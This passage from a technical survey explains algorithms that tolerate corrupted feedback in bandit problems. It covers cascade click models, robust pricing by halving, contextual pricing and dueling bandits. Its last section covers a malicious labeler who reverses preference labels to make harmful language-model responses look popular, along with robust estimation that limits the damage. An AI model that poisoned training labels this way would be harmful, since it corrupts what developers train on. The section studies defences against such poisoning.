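Their algorithm tracks the probability of reaching a state and taking an action, given a particular outcome of the vulnerable steps. For a fixed policy, the adversary cannot change this probability, so it is the same in every episode. Only the chance of that outcome varies, and the algorithm treats that chance as part of the loss. This requires knowing which steps are vulnerable. For a learner that does not know, Schlisselberg and colleagues give a method whose regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T.

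## Yes-or-no feedback: clicks, prices and comparisons

In many applications, the learner sees only one bit per round, such as whether a visitor clicks, whether a customer buys, or which of two options a judge prefers. The adversary can corrupt this bit only by flipping it, so C counts flipped bits instead of adding up changes of different sizes. One answer can also tell the learner something about many options, so a false answer does more harm. Regret in this section means clean regret.

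### Clicks on ranked lists

In the cascade model, a user reads a list of search results from the top, clicks the first item that appeals to them and stops. Each of K items has an unknown probability of appealing to a user, and the learner shows m of them in each round. The learner's reward is 1 if the user clicks any item. If the user clicks the third item, the learner knows that the first two did not appeal and the third did, but gets no information about the items below.

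If an attacker erases a click on the first of five items, the user appears to have read the whole list and liked nothing, so the learner records a failure for all five. Xie and colleagues, who extended the two-speed algorithm and the multi-layer race to this problem, count such a round as one unit of corruption. A total corruption of C still shifts each item's average by at most C/n after n observations, as in the ordinary bandit.

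The elimination rule also had to change, because the learner now needs m good items instead of one. The learner keeps a separate set of candidates for each position in the list, and removes an item from position k once the intervals of k other items lie wholly above its own. An item that is clearly worse than exactly two others is therefore removed from the first two positions but can still appear in the third.

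Let Δ(a) be the difference in appeal between the mth-best item and a worse item a. Without knowing C, the learner has regret of order

Σ m · ( KC·log(KT/δ) + log T ) · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is m times the bound for the multi-layer race, and C still multiplies 1/Δ(a).

Xie and colleagues simulated a million rounds, each with a list of five items chosen from 500, whose probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The attacker erased every click except those on the least appealing item. In one test it attacked 10,000 rounds out of every 100,000, and in the other it attacked the first 100,000 rounds. They ran similar tests on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The table gives the average regret over ten runs. CascadeUCB1 is a form of UCB for lists, and the Ranked Bandits Algorithm (RBA) is designed for arbitrary clicks.

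| Algorithm | 500 items, periodic attack | 500 items, early attack | MovieLens, periodic attack | MovieLens, early attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed, known C | 2,499 | 68,876 | 4,246 | 24,327 |
| Multi-layer, unknown C | 4,930 | 72,468 | 51,246 | 66,342 |
| CascadeUCB1 | 23,290 | 134,457 | 208,507 | 114,811 |
| RBA | 31,318 | 81,415 | 89,039 | 92,246 |

Xie and colleagues' algorithms have a smaller lead over the best competitor under early attacks than under periodic ones. With 500 items, that competitor's regret is 9.3 times that of the two-speed algorithm under the periodic attack, but only 1.2 times under the early one. Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their algorithms' lead is even larger under early attacks.

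The runs also provide little evidence about the slow copy, because with C close to 100,000 it gets only about ten rounds out of a million. The intervals can't have been as wide as in the theorem. With those widths, the learner would have shown nearly random lists for tens of thousands of rounds before its first elimination, and its regret would have passed 10,000 by then.

### One false answer in a search by halving

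Pricing is more vulnerable to corruption. Suppose a seller offers the same product to a stream of buyers who all value it at an unknown amount v between 0 and 1. In each round, the seller posts a price p and sees only whether the buyer accepts. An honest buyer accepts if p is at most v. The seller loses almost nothing by pricing slightly below v, but loses the whole sale by pricing slightly above it.

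The seller can find v by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. It first posts 0.5, then searches between 0.5 and 1 after a sale or between 0 and 0.5 after a refusal. After 20 answers the range is narrower than a millionth, and from then on the seller posts its lower end.

Now suppose v is 0.7 and the adversary reports the first sale, at 0.5, as a refusal. The seller then searches only below 0.5, where every price sells, and settles just under 0.5. It loses 0.2 in every round, so one false answer causes a regret of about 200,000 over a million rounds. A false sale can be worse. If v is 0.3 and the adversary reports a sale at 0.5, the seller settles at a price of at least 0.5 and never makes a sale.

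### Checks that undo a mistake

*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) makes halving robust by testing both ends of the current range before each step. If the range contains v, the price at the lower end produces a sale and the price at the upper end does not. Any other result means some answer was false, and the seller returns to the previous, wider range. In the example, the false refusal narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5. The seller then tests 0.5, makes a sale and returns to the full range.

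The ranges form a tree in which each range splits into two halves, and the leaves are ranges no wider than 1/T. The seller is searching for the leaf that contains v. A step with honest answers moves the seller one branch closer to this leaf, and a step with a false answer moves it at most one branch away. The seller starts log₂T branches away, so it needs at most about log₂T + 2C search steps, of up to three rounds each, to reach the leaf and recover from false answers.

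The seller must still confirm that it has reached the right leaf. If it knows C, it repeats the two tests until they have passed C + 1 times. On a wrong leaf, every pass requires a false answer, so C + 1 passes prove that the leaf is right. The total regret is of order C + log T.

When C is known, much older work leads to the same bound. In Ulam's game, a player must find a number by asking yes-or-no questions, and up to C of the answers may be lies. Rivest and colleagues analyzed the game in 1980, and Kalupahana and colleagues show that the exact 1980 formula implies that order C + log T questions are enough.

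If the seller doesn't know C, no number of passes is conclusive. It soon notices a leaf that is too high, because the lower end does not sell. But on a leaf that is too low, the lower end does sell, and only a test of the upper end reveals the mistake. On the right leaf, each such test loses a sale. Kalupahana and colleagues therefore run this test at random, with probability

min( 1, 4 ln(T/δ)/s ),

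where s counts the pairs of rounds that the seller has spent on the leaf. After a test exposes an error, s drops and the tests become more frequent again. For v = 0.7, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the seller runs about 720 of these tests on clean data and loses about 510 in revenue. In general, the regret is of order C + log T·log(T/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Random tests protect the seller only under weak corruption. An adversary that saw the price first could make a valuation of 0.7 look like 0.5 by reporting each sale at a price above 0.5 as a refusal. That would take fewer than 800 false answers and cause a regret of about 200,000.

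### Prices that depend on the product

Most sellers offer more than one product. In contextual pricing, each product has d features, such as the location and cleanliness of a holiday apartment, and the buyer's valuation is a linear function of these features with unknown coefficients θ. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to allow false answers in this problem.

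On clean data, the seller can keep the set of all coefficient vectors that fit the answers so far, and each answer cuts off part of the set. But one false answer can cut off the true vector θ. Krishnamurthy and colleagues first assume a known limit on the number of false answers, and make a cut only if it keeps every vector that contradicts no more answers than that limit. These vectors always include θ. A cut along a single past answer may never be safe in this sense, but some other cut is safe once the seller has enough answers. They add layers to handle an unknown C, and the regret is then of order Cd³ times a power of log T.

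The algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider, 2022) keeps every vector, much as BARBAR keeps every arm. It spreads a total weight of 1 over the vectors and guesses a median of the valuations they imply. After each answer, it multiplies the weights on the side the answer supports by 3/2 and those on the other side by 1/2, but leaves the weights in a narrow band around the guess unchanged.

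When a guess misses the valuation by at least ε, a true answer multiplies the weight close to θ by 3/2, while a false answer at worst halves it. Since this weight cannot exceed 1, each false answer allows at most ln 2/ln 1.5, or about 1.7, additional misses. The total number of misses is of order C + d log(1/ε), and the learner does not need to know C.

That result is good for estimating a valuation, for example to find the right dose of a drug, but not for setting a price. The median is repeatedly slightly above the valuation, and a seller who charges it loses the whole sale each time.

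*Robust Contextual Pricing* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2025) instead runs C + 1 copies of an algorithm for clean data and posts the highest price that any active copy suggests. A refusal updates the copy that suggested the price, and a sale updates a random copy. At most C answers are false and each updates only one copy, so at least one copy, the clean one, never receives a false answer. When the posted price sells, the seller loses no more than it would have at the clean copy's price. But the clean copy receives only about 1/(C + 1) of the sales and learns more slowly, so the regret grows in proportion to C, to order Cd·log log T.

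The factor log log T comes from the clean problem, where Kleinberg and Leighton showed in 2003 that a seller can do better than halving. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can have regret of order C + log log T, even for a single product and a known C. Kalupahana and colleagues therefore accept a log T term in exchange for an additive bound. For one product and a million rounds, C + log₂T is smaller than C·log₂log₂T once C exceeds about six, ignoring constants. The lower bound does not show that log T is necessary, because when C is of order log log T, it only requires regret of order C²/log C, which is far smaller than log T.

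In *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, Castiglioni and Stradi (2026) obtained an additive bound for products with features. Their algorithm searches with the weights of Paes Leme and colleagues, and adds a rule for when to stop searching and post a safe price.

The seller stores its past guesses, with the features of each product, in 2C̄ + 1 separate evidence sets. A set gives an interval for a new product's valuation once the product's features are close to a combination of features already in the set. When every set gives an interval, the seller posts the (C̄ + 1)-st largest of the lower ends. This price is at most the true valuation and within 1/(4T) of it if at most C̄ of the sets contain a bad entry. When some set can't give an interval, the seller posts the median guess and learns from the answer. Each set takes only order d entries, because every new entry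 has to add a new direction.

The seller cannot tell whether a median guess was close to the valuation, so it stores every guess and treats the inaccurate ones as further corruption. This raises C̄ to 5C + 20d log T, and the regret is of order Cd + d² log T.

When C is unknown, Castiglioni and Stradi keep a single evidence set, empty it whenever an answer contradicts it, and test slightly higher prices in randomly chosen rounds. The probability of a test falls only for features and predicted prices similar to those already tested, because many successful tests on small apartments are no reason to stop testing large houses.

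| Work | Regret, known C | Regret, unknown C |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Cd³ log²T | (C + log T)·d³ log²T·log(1/δ) |
| Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues | Cd log log T | (C/δ + log(T/δ))·d log log T |
| Kalupahana and colleagues, one product | C + log T | C + log T·log(T/δ) |
| Castiglioni and Stradi | Cd + d² log T | Cd + d² log T + d log T·log(T/δ) |

The new method is slow because finding the median takes time of order T^d, or about 10³⁰ operations per round with five features and a million rounds. Castiglioni and Stradi leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve a similar bound, and they suspect that the dependence on d can be improved.

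Other papers change the assumptions about valuations. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) allows nonlinear valuations that vary gradually with the features. In *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers*, Lykouris, Nietert and colleagues (2025) assume that buyers belong to several types, drawn from an unknown distribution. The corruption model handles such a market badly because, if a tenth of the buyers differ from the main type, their answers can make C as large as T/10, and the bounds above are then linear in T.

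### What it costs not to know the budget

Kalupahana and colleagues left open whether an unknown C requires the extra log²T. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that it does: if a seller doesn't know C, no algorithm can guarantee, for every C and with probability at least 1 − 1/T, regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log²T. This holds even for a single product and a randomized algorithm.

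The proof compares two markets. In the first, v is ½ and every answer is true. In the second, v is 1 and an adversary changes the answers to match those in the first market. Prices up to ½ sell in both, so the seller can tell the markets apart only by posting a higher price. In the first market, each higher price loses a sale worth ½, so a seller with low regret in that market can post only a few such prices.

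The proof divides the rounds into disjoint intervals, each running from some round s to round qs, where q is a constant. About log T of these intervals fit into T rounds. If the seller posts fewer than a small multiple of log²T high prices in total, at least half of the intervals each contain at most a small multiple of log T high prices. The proof picks one interval that is likely to be in this half.

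In the second market, the adversary attacks the first s rounds and another s rounds chosen at random from that interval, so C is 2s. In the attacked rounds, it reports a sale only if the price is at most ½. Each high price in the interval has a constant chance of falling in an attacked round. With so few high prices, the chance that they all fall in attacked rounds is at least 1/√T.

When that happens, the seller sees what it would have seen in the first market, so it keeps its price at or below ½ in nearly all of the interval's (q − 1)s rounds and loses at least ½ in each of them. If q is large enough, this loss exceeds the multiple of C that the guarantee allows. The guarantee then fails with a probability of order 1/√T, far above the permitted 1/T.

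The seller needs on the order of log T high prices in an interval to reduce the chance of missing the attack to 1/T. An adversary with a larger budget could start its attack later, so the seller needs this many in each of the roughly log T intervals, for a total on the order of log²T high prices.

The argument does not apply to a seller that knows C, since that seller can set different prices in the two markets even if the answers are the same. The theorem also does not rule out a smaller term for average regret or for a fixed error probability such as 1%. The proven extra regret is tiny at ordinary horizons. For regret of C plus a remainder, the proof excludes remainders up to about log²T/203, which is less than 1 even at a million rounds.

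### Comparing two options

Users often find it easier to choose between two options than to rate either one. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two of K arms and sees only which one wins. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, assume that one arm, the Condorcet winner, beats every other arm with probability above ½. The gap Δ(a) is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats arm a, minus ½, and the regret in a round is the sum of the two arms' gaps. A round has zero regret only if the learner plays the Condorcet winner against itself, which yields no information.

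The arms other than the best one may beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Comparing two of these arms then adds regret without giving any information about the best arm, whereas every play in an ordinary bandit improves the estimate of the played arm's mean.

Agarwal and colleagues adapt BARBAR into an algorithm that keeps one arm as an anchor, its current guess at the winner, and draws challengers at random, choosing arms with small estimated gaps more often. A challenger that has won more than half of all its comparisons with the anchor becomes the new anchor. At the end of each epoch, the algorithm estimates the gaps from the challengers' results. Results against a wrong anchor distort these estimates, so the proof treats them as additional corruption and bounds their number.

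The corruption is weak, because the adversary reverses outcomes before the learner draws a pair. Let C* be the number of reversed outcomes in pairs that include the winner, whether or not the learner plays them. With high probability, the regret is of order

K²C*/Δ + Σ K² log(K/Δ(a))/Δ(a)² + Σ log T/Δ(a),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors in the last sum, where Δ is the smallest gap. Reversing outcomes between two poor arms does not increase the bound at all. But each reversal that involves the winner counts for much more than in BARBAR, whose corruption term is KC. With ten arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, the factor is 1,000 instead of 10, ignoring constants. The constants are also large. For ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the first epoch alone would take 1.4 million rounds.

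*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) treats corrupted comparisons as a case of the self-bounding constraint, which was also used to prove the bounds for Tsallis-INF. The resulting regret is sublinear in T whenever C is, but it grows with K² and 1/Δ. *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) considers strong corruption, where the adversary can limit its reversals to the pairs that the learner plays.

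### Preference labels for language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons of this kind. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. A malicious labeler can reverse the marks to make harmful responses look popular.

Uncertainty weighting, the idea behind CW-OFUL, also works for such labels. Suppose each response has d known features, its quality is linear in them, and the probability that a person prefers the first response is a logistic function of the difference in quality. The learner fits the coefficients by maximum likelihood, giving less weight to uncertain comparisons, and the guarantee again covers strong corruption. If C is known, the regret is of order d√T + dC, multiplied by factors that grow where the logistic curve is flat.

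The logistic curve already allows for honest mistakes, so C counts only labels reversed on purpose. The guarantee covers the quality of the responses the learner shows while it collects labels, but not a neural network whose features change during training or a model trained on a fixed set of labels collected in advance. It also assumes that all honest labelers share the same coefficients, so real disagreement between groups of people counts as corruption. Even when these assumptions hold, the term dC is useful only if the share of reversed labels is well below 1/d. With 100 features, reversing 1% of the labels makes dC equal to T, so the bound is linear in T.
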